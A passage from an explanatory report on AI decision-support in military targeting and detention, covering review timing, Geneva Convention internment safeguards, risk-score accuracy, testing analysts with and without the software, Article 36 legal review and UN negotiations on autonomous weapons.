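Here e is the chance that the review exposes a wrong target, c the number of deaths that cancelling the strike would avoid, s the chance that a real target escapes or fires during the review, and h the number of people it would then kill. If e is 3% and c is 6, e × c is 0.18. For a launcher about to fire, s might be 30% and h 4, so s × h is 1.2, and the crew should rely on a much shorter check. For a warehouse full of ammunition, if s is 0.5% and h is still 4, s × h is 0.02, and the review is clearly worth the wait. This comparison cannot settle whether a particular strike is lawful, and the estimates will be rough.

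The objection is therefore strong for mobile weapons and for troops under fire. It is weaker for decisions to attack a particular person, because where he is and who is with him may change within minutes, but whether he is a fighter usually doesn't. If the accounts of Lavender and Where's Daddy? are accurate, the Israeli army could have examined whether a man was a fighter at any time between marking him and receiving the alert that he was home.

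Commanders can reply that a sudden opening attack on hundreds of fixed targets protects their own forces by leaving the enemy less able to strike back. That is a good reason to strike the targets together, but it doesn't justify reviewing them quickly, since the side that starts a war usually picks the day. Twenty reviewers could give 1,000 targets two half-hour reviews each in just over four days, and then recheck only what had changed.

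If urgent targets are exempt from full review, commanders will also use the exemption for targets that aren't urgent. Lawfare's *The Biden Administration Faces a Reckoning Decades in the Making* argues that the American military had a careful targeting process during the war against the Islamic State but routinely circumvented it, and proposes audits after strikes as a deterrent. Auditors could take a random sample of the strikes that commanders had called urgent and check whether the target would have been lost in the time a full review takes. If half of the sample were warehouses, which don't move, commanders would have been using the exemption to avoid waiting for review.

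## Decisions to detain, review and release

A decision to intern someone allows checks that are seldom possible in targeting. The person is already in custody, so he can't launch an attack while officers look for a document, and they can question him about his calls and payments. Unlike a mistaken air strike, a mistaken internment can also be ended if a court or board later reviews the decision and releases him.

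The time available for each case depends on how many people a force detains. *Predicting Enemies* (Deeks 2018) puts the number of people the US military detained in Afghanistan and Iraq at 150,000 or more, and cites a figure of about 15,000 for Camp Bucca in Iraq in 2008 and 2009. Reviewing 15,000 people twice a year would take 30,000 hearings, or about 115 every working day. If each board can hear six cases a day, the camp needs 20 boards. With only five, each internee would get a hearing roughly every two years, and the force would be tempted to let a score decide who gets one sooner.

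### The tests in the Fourth Geneva Convention

The Fourth Geneva Convention governs the internment of civilians in wars between states, and the test for internment depends on where the civilians are. Article 42 covers foreigners on a state's own territory and allows the state to intern them "only if the security of the Detaining Power makes it absolutely necessary". Article 78 covers occupied territory, where the occupying power must consider internment "necessary, for imperative reasons of security". According to EJIL: Talk!'s *GC IV*, internment should be exceptional in both settings. Neither article allows a force to intern someone because their neighbours support the enemy.

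The Convention also requires reviews, in slightly different terms:

| | On the state's own territory | In occupied territory |
|---|---|---|
| First challenge | A court or administrative board reconsiders the decision as soon as possible (Article 43) | The internee may appeal (Article 78) |
| Later reviews | At least twice a year (Article 43) | Periodically, if possible every six months, by a competent body (Article 78) |

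Under Article 43, later reviews are held with a view to changing the decision in the internee's favour, if circumstances permit. A board therefore has to ask whether internment is still necessary. Software that only confirms that the original reasons are still on file does not help the board answer that.

Article 5 lets a state withhold some of the Convention's rights from a person it definitely suspects of hostile activities, but the state must restore them as soon as its security allows. The ICRC published an updated commentary on the whole Convention in October 2025, after five years of research and consultations. *Protecting civilians in good faith* (Henckaerts, 2025) presents the commentary as a practical guide to applying the safeguards.

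### Prisoners of war and non-international conflicts

Captured members of an enemy state's armed forces generally become prisoners of war. Because of this status, their captors may hold them until active hostilities end, without showing that each is dangerous or reviewing each case periodically. Trumbull, in the *Virginia Journal of International Law*, explains that military necessity justifies this only because such prisoners are legally obliged to return to the battlefield. A threat score has almost no role here, although software may help establish whether a captive is a soldier.

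In conflicts between a state and an armed group, treaties offer much less guidance. Common Article 3 of the Geneva Conventions and Additional Protocol II contain little on whom a state may detain and no requirement for periodic review. The United States nevertheless set up review boards in Iraq, Afghanistan and Guantanamo, though it treated the processes at Guantanamo and in Afghanistan as discretionary (Bridgeman 2019). Jelena Pejic, a former ICRC legal adviser, argues in the Lieber Institute's *In Honor of Françoise Hampson* that a court or board must review civilian internment in these conflicts too. A man arrested for his phone calls could thus be protected by a treaty in one kind of conflict, but only by a policy that the detaining force can change in the other.

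### What armed forces are known to use

Biometric identification is the only use of AI in conflict detention with a substantial public record. Pejic reports that coalition forces in Afghanistan collected fingerprints, iris scans and photographs from almost nine million people, and that the US military enrolled about two million in Iraq. Officers used the Afghan databases to check detainees against watchlists and link them to evidence of insurgent activity. Israel has used facial recognition in the occupied Palestinian territories to identify suspects for arrest.

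There is still very little evidence that armed forces use software to predict how dangerous a detainee is. Pejic found no publicly confirmed case of a detention decision based entirely on an algorithm. In 2018, Deeks found no evidence that the US military was studying civilian courts' risk scores for this purpose, but she acknowledged that it might already have developed something similar. The ICRC says future operations will likely use AI to support decisions on whom to detain. The score of 71 and the one-page summary in the mechanic's case are therefore possible future uses, while the fingerprint search at the checkpoint is established practice.

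### The mechanic's case from capture to release

Suppose the force that stopped the mechanic occupies his province in a war between states, so Article 78 applies. On the first day, a fingerprint search can show within seconds whether soldiers have recorded him before, but a large database also produces chance matches. If it holds two million people and the software wrongly matches one pair in a million, a search for a man who isn't in it will return two wrong names on average. An examiner therefore has to compare the prints, and somebody has to check the mechanic's papers and ask him who he is.

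Software can also list the eleven calls to the bomb-maker by date, but it can't establish who made them. The detainee may have bought the phone second-hand in the spring. An interpreter should ask him about this at once, before anyone reveals which calls matter and while soldiers can still find the seller.

For the initial decision, the system supplies a timeline, the score of 71 and a summary of the ninety-page file. The board then hears the man, who explains that the bomb-maker brought a van to his garage. The garage's ledger shows repairs on the dates of seven calls, and a receipt shows that the money came from a cousin. The informant's handler asks him how he knew about the mechanic and learns that he had only repeated a rumour about the calls, so his report adds no independent evidence.

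The four remaining calls all fall in the two days before a bombing, and the mechanic can't remember what they were about. The board must decide whether they make internment necessary for imperative reasons of security, or whether a milder measure would do, such as weekly reporting to a police station. Pejic describes internment as the most severe measure of control the law allows. Suppose the board, perhaps wrongly, decides to intern him.

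Six months later, the system still returns 71, because every entry behind the score concerns the past. A hurried board could mistake the unchanged score for a second opinion. The software would be more useful if it searched for new information. Suppose soldiers have since arrested the bomb-maker, and the software finds a complaint about a broken gearbox in the transcript of his interrogation. An interpreter checks the transcript against the recording for errors. An officer then asks the mechanic which faults he repaired that month, without mentioning gearboxes, and the mechanic describes the same repair.

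The force releases a detainee when internment is no longer necessary, and he doesn't have to prove that he is harmless. Fingerprints can confirm that the right man is leaving the camp, but the force must also correct his record in every database that received the label "security threat". If the label remains, soldiers at the next checkpoint will stop him again, and the next version of the model may learn from his file as an example of a dangerous person.

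Deleting data can also protect people if the force later loses control of its databases. The Taliban gained access to the American-built biometric databases after taking over Afghanistan in 2021. According to reports that Pejic cites, Taliban fighters used the databases to find and detain or execute former security personnel.

### Recommendation 14 and direct contact

The ICRC's fourteenth preliminary recommendation covers detention operations. States must ensure that decision-support systems do not worsen detainees' treatment or conditions of detention. Authorities should also keep direct contact with detainees, which the ICRC considers essential for building trust, understanding the situation, keeping order without force, noticing problems early and ensuring that conditions are lawful.

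Contact between guards and detainees also improves the evidence before a board. Hackett and Comninos, who work on detention at the ICRC, describe software that manages people's movements inside a camp, freeing guards for other tasks, including combat. If the camp then has too few guards who speak with the mechanic, nobody may learn that he is diabetic or that another prisoner is threatening him. A log of movements through doors and corridors would not record either fact. The ICRC holds that only human authorities can properly decide whether to detain someone and for how long, taking account of factors such as age and health.

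The recommendation does not specify how much contact is enough. A force could require a private conversation with each internee, in his own language, shortly before every review, and let him add to the file. Guards' impressions deserve less weight than documents, because someone who plans to attack may behave well until his release.

### The double black box

Hackett and Comninos describe two barriers that can keep an internee from learning why he is interned. The system may be so opaque that even the officers cannot follow how it reached its recommendation. The authorities may also withhold part of what they do know, to protect an informant or an interception method. Hackett and Comninos call this combination a double black box. Deeks had earlier used the phrase for a different combination, military operations that outsiders can hardly oversee and algorithms whose predictions are hard to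 explain.

The Convention's right to challenge internment implies a requirement for the reasons that the force gives. An appeal is of little use to the mechanic unless he knows which facts to dispute. He can't dispute a score of 71, since it may well be the number that the formula produces. Nor can he do much with an allegation such as "links to a hostile network". He needs to know the conduct, dates, places and people involved, as far as the force can disclose them. Compare two notices:

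> You are interned because our assessment shows that you are a threat to security.

> You are interned because you phoned this man four times on 3 and 4 May, two days before the bombing at the market, and have not explained why. We have accepted your explanation of seven other calls and of the money from abroad.

From the second notice, he knows to look for a customer, a delivery note or a colleague who remembers those days. A board can test a draft notice by asking what an innocent person could produce to refute it, and if there is nothing, the notice is too vague.

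The notice must also give the real reasons. If the board would have released the mechanic without the score, the four calls do not fully explain his internment, however precisely the notice describes them. The board should therefore be able to justify its decision from the facts alone, and a score whose origin it can't explain should not change the outcome. Hackett and Comninos similarly conclude that a system that can't give internees meaningful information about the reasons for their detention is unlikely to comply with the law.

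Secrecy is harder to solve, because even a fully transparent program may rely on a source whose life would be in danger if the force named him. The force can often disclose the allegation without identifying the source. If it can't, a representative with security clearance could question the evidence on the internee's behalf, but may be unable to ask the internee about the crucial detail. A board should give less weight to evidence that the internee had no chance to answer.

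### Deeks and the portability trap

Deeks expected armed forces to adapt the risk scores that courts use for bail and parole, and she saw benefits in this. A force knows little about its enemy when a war begins, but it learns about people's associations and travel routes as it detains them, and about their later behaviour after it releases them. She argued that if American forces had carefully recorded this information for the tens of thousands of people they held in Iraq, an algorithm might have helped them decide whom to release.

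Deeks's follow-up article, *Detaining by algorithm* (2019), warns against copying the civilian tools, citing the "portability trap". The computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian and his co-authors use this term for the failure to see that a program built for one social setting may mislead or do harm in another. For example, a court's tool may treat unemployment as a sign of risk, but in a town where bombs have destroyed the factory, being unemployed mostly indicates that a person used to work there.

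The labels are also weaker. A criminal conviction follows the presentation of substantial evidence, and even an arrest in the United States requires probable cause, but an intelligence officer's label of "threat" may not have been tested as rigorously. Bridgeman doubts whether a usable model is possible in a fast-moving conflict. Developers would first need to know which earlier detentions had been correct, and if alliances changed, earlier warning signs could point to the wrong people. She also asks whether such a tool would be more accurate, cheaper or faster than existing procedures.

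Hackett and Comninos also warn that a program that works lawfully in a high-security prison could make unlawful recommendations in a prisoner-of-war camp without any technical fault. The program might recommend keeping people in their cells, but prisoners of war are not serving a punishment and must have extensive freedom of movement within their camp.

Deeks also discusses the objection that a score judges a person by what others have done. She replies that the prediction may still be more reliable than the alternative, that officers can consider facts outside the model, and that judges also compare defendants with people they remember. These replies do not make the score itself a ground for internment. The comparison with judges is also limited, because a lawyer can address an officer's remembered case at a hearing if the officer mentions it.

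One of her questions suggests a more defensible use. A force could release people with a low threat score unless an official makes a compelling case for holding them, and attach no consequence to a high score. This fits the law, which requires a justification for internment but not for release. Pejic similarly wants such models to recommend detention only with very high confidence. Boards would have to avoid counting the lack of a low score against someone.

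### Risk scores in criminal courts

Courts have used risk scores long enough for researchers to measure how well the scores work. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews this research, most of it American. One common measure, the AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen person who later offends has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who doesn't. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1. A systematic review of six tools for pretrial decisions found AUCs between 0.64 and 0.73.

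Those values are better than chance but far from what a test of "imperative reasons" seems to require. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 detainees would attack if released, and a score has an AUC of 0.73. If both groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that flags 5% of the harmless detainees would flag 45 of them and only about 22 of the dangerous ones, so about two out of three flagged people would be harmless. A score built on wartime intelligence could easily do worse.

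The best-known dispute concerns COMPAS, a commercial score used in American courts. Critics argued that among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants had received high-risk ratings more often than white ones. The company replied that a given rating meant about the same risk in both groups. Both claims can be true, because a score can't equalise every kind of error between groups that reoffend at different rates. Both sides could use records of later arrests as evidence, which armed forces would mostly lack.

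COMPAS also shows that a score can be opaque without being complicated. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that its maker publishes little about how it works, although attempts to reconstruct it suggest something close to a simple weighted sum. An armed force can avoid this opacity by buying only scoring tools whose formulas its boards may see.

### The outcomes that nobody sees

Checking whether a risk score or a review board was right requires knowing what the person would have done if released. Nobody can observe this for people who stay in detention, which statisticians call the selective labels problem. A wrongful release may be followed by a widely reported attack, but a wrongful internment never appears as an error in the data.

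Suppose again that 100 of 1,000 internees would attack if released. The table compares a lenient board with a strict one:

| | Released | Attacks by those released | Harmless people still interned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient board | 400 | 10 | 510 |
| Strict board | 100 | 1 | 801 |

The strict board is holding 291 more people who would have harmed nobody, but the force can observe only the first two columns of numbers. Those show the board's errors falling from ten to one, and its members may receive praise for it. A model that developers tune to reduce recorded errors will also drift towards holding more harmless people. If the force interns everyone who scores above 70, nobody with such a score will be free to prove it wrong by living peacefully.

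The mechanic's score of 71 is affected by these hidden errors, because the model compares him with earlier detainees, some of whom may have been held by mistake.

Researchers sometimes assume that detained people would have behaved like released people with the same score. This assumption fails if boards detained people for reasons that are missing from the data, such as a threat made during the hearing. A better method compares decision-makers who differ in leniency. When a court assigns cases to judges at random, researchers can use the behavior of people released by a lenient judge to estimate how some of the people jailed by a strict judge would have behaved. They can't use this method to estimate how people whom even the most lenient judge detains would have behaved.

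Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a 2018 study by Kleinberg and others that applied this method to bail decisions. In a simulation, the researchers' algorithm could have cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. This result is the best argument in this literature for using scores. But the algorithm was trained on a very large set of court records (more than 500,000 defendants in New York City, according to Deeks), and no judge had to decide whether to follow it.

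An armed force could assign cases to its boards at random and make the same comparison. A camp closure or prisoner exchange can also supply some of the missing outcomes, because it frees people the boards had chosen to hold. But the force would see only what they did after internment, which may have changed them. Deeks cites news reports that many later members of the Islamic State had spent time in American detention in Iraq, where some became radicalised.

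### The randomised trial in Wisconsin

A score's accuracy in a simulation matters little if the score does not improve people's decisions. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, tested whether the Public Safety Assessment improved judges' decisions in Dane County, Wisconsin. The assessment uses a person's age and criminal history to rate the risks of missing a court date, committing a new crime and committing a new violent crime. Another formula turns these ratings into a recommendation to release the person on a signature alone or to require cash bail. The trial randomized whether the judge saw the assessment in each of 1,891 first-arrest cases.

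The random assignment solves part of the missing-outcome problem. Suppose that each group contains 1,000 people, of whom an unknown number N would do no harm if released. Without the score, the judge releases 630 harmless people and 70 who reoffend. With it, the judge releases 655 harmless people and 65 who reoffend. The judge therefore wrongly detains N − 630 people in the first group and N − 655 in the second. Random assignment makes N about equal in both groups, so it cancels out when we compare them. The score has spared about 25 harmless people from detention and prevented about 5 wrongful releases, although the total number of wrongful detentions remains unknown.

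In the real trial, the judge's decision differed from the recommendation in 30% of cases without the assessment and 24% with it, but the share of people who had to post cash bail stayed at about 25%. The rate of wrong decisions did not change significantly for any of the three risks. Following the recommendations automatically would have required cash bail from more people who would have done no harm, and replacing the judge with a large language model also gave worse results.

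*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai and colleagues, 2020), an earlier analysis of the trial, also found little overall effect. There were tentative signs that the assessment made the judge more lenient towards women and stricter with men whom it rated as risky. Both analyses used incomplete data from a trial of one tool in one county. Neither supports the idea that judges simply obey a score, but a Wisconsin judge does not face the pressures of a military board, where an officer who releases an internee may fear that the internee will kill someone in the officer's own unit.

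A force could run the same kind of trial with its review boards. It would give every internee a full hearing and randomly choose which boards see the score. Measuring outcomes would be harder than it is for a court, whose records show who missed a hearing, because an army often can't tell who planted a bomb. The force would also need to follow about 3,100 released people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 2.5% to 1.5% in the share who carry out attacks.

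## Testing and legal review before use

A force can test a new system with its targeting staff before the system influences any attack. Developers often test a model alone, for instance by counting how many vehicles it labels correctly. The result can't show how many civilian objects the force will attack, because analysts may correct the model's errors, overlook them or reject correct labels. How analysts respond depends on the screen, their training and the time they have. In the fifth of its preliminary recommendations, the ICRC asks that testing cover how users are likely to interact with a system and how the system affects their ability to distinguish civilians from combatants and to decide on internment.

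### Comparing users, system and both together

Suppose testers assemble 400 files on vehicles and buildings whose true use they know. Half are military and half are civilian. One group of analysts judges the files from the footage and records alone, and another group also sees the system's output. The testers assign analysts to the groups at random, and they record what the system would have decided by itself. The results might be:

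| | Users without the system | System alone | Users with the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian objects approved as targets (of 200) | 30 | 40 | 36 |
| Military objects missed (of 200) | 40 | 20 | 16 |
| Correct decisions | 82.5% | 85% | 87% |
| Time per case | 12 minutes | a few seconds | 4 minutes |

Analysts with the system approve attacks on six more civilian objects than analysts without it. A vendor could still truthfully advertise that analysts with the system are three times as fast, and more accurate than either the analysts or the system alone.

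The force needs to know what share of wrong outputs users catch, what share of right outputs they reject, and how long each case takes. In this example, users catch 18 of the system's 60 wrong outputs (30%) and reject 10 of its 340 right outputs (about 3%). They catch 10 of the 20 military objects that the system labelled civilian (50%) but only 8 of the 40 civilian objects that it labelled military (20%), a more dangerous weakness that a single catch rate would hide.

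A further group should use the system with 12 minutes per case. If its members approve only 20 civilian objects, the extra mistakes came from hurrying, and the force can prevent them by giving analysts more time. If they still approve 36, the system's output is probably misleading them.

The difference between 30 and 36 could easily be due to chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 15% to 18%, testers would need about 2,400 independent judgements of civilian objects in each group. They would need more if a few confusing files caused most of the errors.

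Comparing results before and after a force adopts a system is easier but gives much weaker evidence. The newsletter *This Week in Palantalk* (Banner and Backbone, 2026) gives the figures behind the Airwars investigation of Somalia. Maven reached Somalia in December 2017. Airwars attributes 64 strikes to US forces over the preceding two years and 153 over the following two. The documented civilian death toll rose from at least 25 to at least 79, or from about 0.39 to 0.52 per strike. But in the same period, the United States loosened its targeting rules and let lower-ranking officers approve strikes. Nobody can separate Maven's effect from the effect of those changes, a problem that random assignment solves.

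### Making the trial hard enough

A good system may make too few errors to test whether its users catch them, so testers have to plant some. The planted errors should resemble those the system makes in practice and those it inherits from its data, such as an outdated label on a building. Testers must score users' answers against the known truth, because users' confidence is a poor measure of accuracy. *Banner and Backbone*, citing Bloomberg's reporting on Minab, describes a chain of about three dozen people and "high confidence throughout" that the school was a military objective.

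When testers plant errors in 15% of outputs, users soon become suspicious and may check more carefully than they would after a month of correct labels. One remedy is to run the concentrated trial and also hide a few errors in weeks of routine exercises.

The ICRC wants the test environment to include the deception an enemy is likely to use. A separate team that knows how the software works should try to fool both the model and the analysts by disguising military objects as civilian ones and making harmless objects look military. If the team only hid launchers in ambulances, users would learn to distrust ambulances and might approve attacks on genuine ones.

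Civilians in the test must also behave as people do in war. The ICRC mentions their "actions and reactions" as well as their presence. After an explosion, for example, neighbours may run towards the damaged building with shovels, and a family may drive away at night without headlights. A model trained on peacetime video, or an analyst who has seen only such video, may mistake either for hostile behaviour.

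Tests should run at the pace the force plans to use. Banner and Backbone reports that a 2024 exercise with Maven aimed at 1,000 targeting decisions an hour, or one every 72 seconds per operator. Testers can't predict how operators would perform at that pace from a trial that allows ten minutes per case. They also can't tell how many decisions were wrong if they count only decisions per hour.

Testers of a system for detention boards could have actors play the internees. One actor might play a man who bought his phone second-hand but mentions this only if a board member asks when he got it. Testers could then see whether boards that read a high threat score ask fewer questions than boards that read the same file without the score.

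### What a clean record proves

Serious errors may be so rare that none appears in a test. If a system fails in a share p of cases, and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in n trials is (1 − p)^n. Testers can rule out a given failure rate with 95% confidence if a system that bad would pass cleanly less than 5% of the time. The boundary is where

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so taking logarithms gives p ≈ 3/n. After 300 trials without a failure, testers can therefore say only that the failure rate is below about 1%. They need 3,000 such trials to say it is below 0.1%.

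Either bound may be too loose for a large campaign. The first 38 days of the war on Iran involved some 13,000 targets. In a campaign of that size, a failure rate of 1% would mean about 130 wrong decisions, and a rate of 0.1% would mean about 13. The 300 trials without a failure can't rule out a rate just below 1%, though they don't show that the rate is that high.

One failure raises the upper bound on the failure rate from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so a single wrong decision in 300 trials is consistent with a failure rate of up to 1.6%. If developers fix the fault, they have to restart the count at zero, because the repaired system is a new version that may have new faults.

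The trials must also be independent. A drone video can supply 3,000 frames of the same lorry, but a model that recognises the lorry in the first frame will probably recognise it in the rest, so the video is closer to one trial than to 3,000. The bound applies only to conditions like those in the test. To claim a failure rate below 0.1% for towns at night, a force needs 3,000 trials in towns at night without a failure. Making the same claim for each of ten combinations of terrain, season and sensor takes 30,000 trials, or 7,500 hours of work if an analyst spends 15 minutes on each trial.

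Testers can save some of that work by measuring the model and its users separately. They run the model alone on many thousands of ordinary files, then give users a random sample of its errors. If the model labels 1% of civilian objects as military and users accept 80% of those labels, users will wrongly approve about 8 in 1,000 civilian objects as military. This works only if the sample comes from the model's own errors, since users may catch clumsy invented mistakes far more easily. The estimate also omits civilian objects that users approve as military against the model's advice.

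### Shadow tests

In a shadow test, a force runs a system on live data but withholds its outputs from the people who decide. For three months, the software might process the same drone feeds that the night shift watches and store each label it assigns with the time and the model version. Staff work as before, so a wrong label can't lead to an attack. The test exposes the system to real weather, worn-out sensors and an enemy trying to hide, which a simulation can only imitate.

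Afterwards, investigators compare the stored labels with the analysts' conclusions. Suppose the two disagree about 150 of 3,000 objects. Investigators then try to find out what those 150 were, using later images, local records or another drone flight. They should also check a random sample of the other 2,850, because the analysts and the system may have made the same mistake. They will never be able to identify some objects, and the results should list those as unknown instead of counting them as correct.

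Withholding every output would be hard to defend if the system identified a school among the next day's targets. An officer outside the targeting team could pass on warnings about civilians but withhold any proposals to attack. The force would have to record each warning passed on, because it changes the decision that investigators later use for comparison.

A shadow test measures the system alone, because no decision-maker sees its output. It can't show whether analysts would check less carefully if they saw the system's label, so the trial with users is still needed. It also works better for software that finds objects than for software that scores people, since three months of watching a man may not establish whether he belongs to an armed group.

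### When to test again

Under the ICRC's sixth recommendation, developers should re-test a system whenever its intended use changes or a modification alters its function or effects. They should also record the limits of the testing and tell users about them, including when all the tests were done in simulation. Under the ninth recommendation, a force should first decide whether to use such a tool for a task at all, and then use it only for tasks and contexts for which it has been specifically and rigorously tested and reviewed. For example, a detector tested on tanks in a desert would need new tests before anyone used it to find vans in a city.

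Frequent model updates make this testing harder to complete. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on a June national security memorandum describes an order to rapidly onboard the most advanced AI models from multiple vendors. It also says fielded systems must be "robust, steerable, controllable". Every new model restarts the count of clean trials, so a force that changes models every few months may never finish 3,000 trials with any of them.

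Testers can reduce the work by running both versions on the same files and giving people only the cases where the answers differ. But an update can make the model more accurate and still cause its users to make more mistakes. Suppose analysts have learned that the old version mistakes cranes for launchers, so they check every crane. The new version labels cranes correctly but mislabels fire engines, where the analysts have learned to trust the model. Each significant update therefore requires some testing with users, even if the new model scores higher on its own.

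Changes outside the software can matter just as much. If a force halves the number of reviewers or redesigns the approval screen, earlier test results no longer show how users and the system perform together. The ICRC's wording doesn't clearly cover a cut in staff, because the system and its intended use stay the same.

A larger change may be coming in the United States. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, describes the unpublished targeting doctrine of April 2026. The doctrine includes a forecast of "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", whereas a human initiates them now. An analyst who now approves strikes would instead have to notice an error and stop the strike in time. Tests of how well analysts approve strikes would be of little use for judging how well they do this. The Pentagon told Bloomberg that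 a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

The argument for reusing old tests is that delay is also risky. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a Pentagon memo of 28 September 2026 on defences against drones. The memo tells approvers to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system, and to reuse other agencies' test results for the same threat. It also bars the services from repeating a safety review of the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. Relying on earlier tests and reviews is sensible if the new location resembles the original one. But the memo doesn't cover targeting software like Maven, for which moving to a new city may itself be a material change.

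### Whether Article 36 covers decision support

A legal review determines whether international law would prohibit the use of a weapon, means or method of warfare in some or all circumstances. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires parties to conduct one whenever they study, develop, acquire or adopt a new weapon, means or method. More than 170 states have joined the protocol, but the United States, Israel and Iran have not. The Pentagon has nevertheless reviewed weapons under its own rules since the 1970s. Governments carry out these reviews themselves and rarely publish them.

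Lawyers disagree about whether a program that recommends where to send a missile is a means or method of warfare. On a narrow reading, it is not, because it harms nobody and only informs a person who decides. Staff also plan attacks with maps and spreadsheets, and nobody expects spreadsheets to undergo legal review. The Pentagon's Law of War Manual offers some support for this focus on the person. In a passage that Banner and Backbone quotes, the manual says that the rules on attacks "impose obligations on persons" and that weapons themselves need not determine whether a target is military.

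On a broad reading, "method" covers a system that finds and ranks targets, because such a system changes how a force fights. Before a 2019 strike at Barisha, in Syria, Maven picked out a vehicle that the people watching had overlooked, and the commander on the ground then ordered the attack, according to the same newsletter. The narrow reading would exempt software that had such an effect from review, even though a slightly different fuse on the missile might need one. The broad reading is more convincing for programs that propose targets or weapons. It is much less convincing for a general map or a translation tool, so states that adopt it need to limit which software it covers.

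In its seventh recommendation, the ICRC says that states must legally review a decision-support system if it forms part of a weapon system or part of the process in which a force will use a weapon system. For other systems involved in decisions to use force, detain or intern, states "should consider" a review, at least as a matter of policy or good practice. The warehouse detector therefore requires a review, while the mechanic's threat score falls under the weaker recommendation because his case involves no weapon. The main text of the ICRC's submission is slightly stronger on detention and says that states should review systems used in detention operations. Many governments give weight to the ICRC's reading, but it does not bind them.

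The recommendation also requires reviewers to consider users' tendencies, such as automation bias. A lawyer can't assess these from the source code or the model's accuracy, so they need the results of the trial with users. Almost no decision-support system would be unlawful in all circumstances, so the most useful outcome of a review is a set of conditions. A reviewer might approve the system in the table for use on fixed buildings if analysts have at least 12 minutes and an independent source, but not for night attacks on vehicles. If the force later drops the 12-minute minimum, the system should need a new review, because the ICRC wants reviews updated after any new use or significant modification.

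Such reviews take time, but a narrow definition of a weapon can shorten them, as the September memo on counter-drone systems shows. The memo sets a target of ten days for lawyers to finish a weapon review once they have the information they need, and it spares passive sensors and other equipment that isn't a weapon from a long review. A similar rule for targeting software would give vendors a strong reason to have their products classified as something other than weapons.

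### What binds armed forces today

No treaty prescribes a three-group trial, a shadow test or a maximum failure rate, but the law on attacks and internment binds the people who decide, whatever software they use. If a commander relies on an untested program when better information is available, a court might find that he failed to take feasible precautions. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I also binds the parties to that treaty, but they disagree about its scope.

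National policy can be much more specific, though a government can change it without other countries' agreement. The main American policy on autonomy in weapons is Pentagon Directive 3000.09, last revised in 2023, which requires appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force. It applies to weapon systems, including some that point out possible targets to an operator. Banner and Backbone notes that it is unclear whether the directive also covers separate staff software such as Maven.

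In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that. The deadline passed in early September. The new version was still unreleased late that month, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards*, citing The Washington Post. The targeting doctrine of April 2026 acknowledges that AI-enhanced decisions require "unambiguous ethical guidelines" but does not supply them.

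The United Nations has addressed military AI outside autonomous weapons only through recommendations. The General Assembly's resolution of December 2024 encouraged states to share good practices voluntarily. In committee, 165 states voted for the draft and two, Russia and North Korea, voted against it, according to the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*. The resolution also asked the Secretary-General for a report, which followed in 2025. The report was meant to summarise states' views and catalogue proposed rules, so it created no duties.

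A second resolution, in 2025, arranged informal exchanges in Geneva about the report. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* records 167 votes in favour and five against, from the United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi. The United States had not voted against the previous year's resolution. The same day, the Assembly voted 118 to 9 to demand human control over nuclear command systems, including those that use AI. The United States, Russia, Britain and France all opposed the text. Its demand is close to the ICRC's clearest case, that AI decision support should never be part of nuclear command systems.

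Some governments have also signed voluntary principles at summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). Only 35 of more than 80 participating states endorsed the text at the summit in A Coruña, Spain, according to Gamereactor's *USA og Kina nekter å undertegne internasjonal erklæring om militær kunstig intelligens*, which relays Reuters. The text calls for human responsibility, clear command structures and, where possible, openness about oversight. France, Germany, Britain and Ukraine signed it, but the United States and China did not.

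The European Union's AI Act is binding, but it excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Poland's armed forces can therefore use their version of Maven without meeting the Act's requirements. If the Polish police used the same software to look for suspects, the exclusion would not cover that use.

### The Geneva talks and the dispute over binding rules

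The most advanced negotiations concern autonomous weapons and take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 parties decide by consensus. A draft discussed in September 2026 would have affected decision support by requiring humans to review military targets identified by AI before an attack. IANS reports that the United States and Russia had this clause removed, along with references to explainability and traceability. The text still said that compliance with the law requires human control and judgement. Its recommendations were non-binding, but they could have become the basis for a treaty.

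On 21 November, the parties agreed to spend two years developing an instrument on autonomous weapons. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that government experts will recommend whether the instrument should be binding. According to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, the mandate does not use the word "negotiate" because some delegations objected to it. Even a strong treaty might not cover Maven, which proposes targets for people to approve and so falls outside the UN's working definition of an autonomous weapon.

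More than 100 states wanted new law, arguing that existing rules don't resolve the problems autonomous weapons raise. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed treaty negotiations. "Technology is moving faster than diplomacy," Brazil's ambassador said, according to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, an Associated Press report. The ICRC regretted the outcome and pointed to an October resolution in which 163 states called for an instrument.

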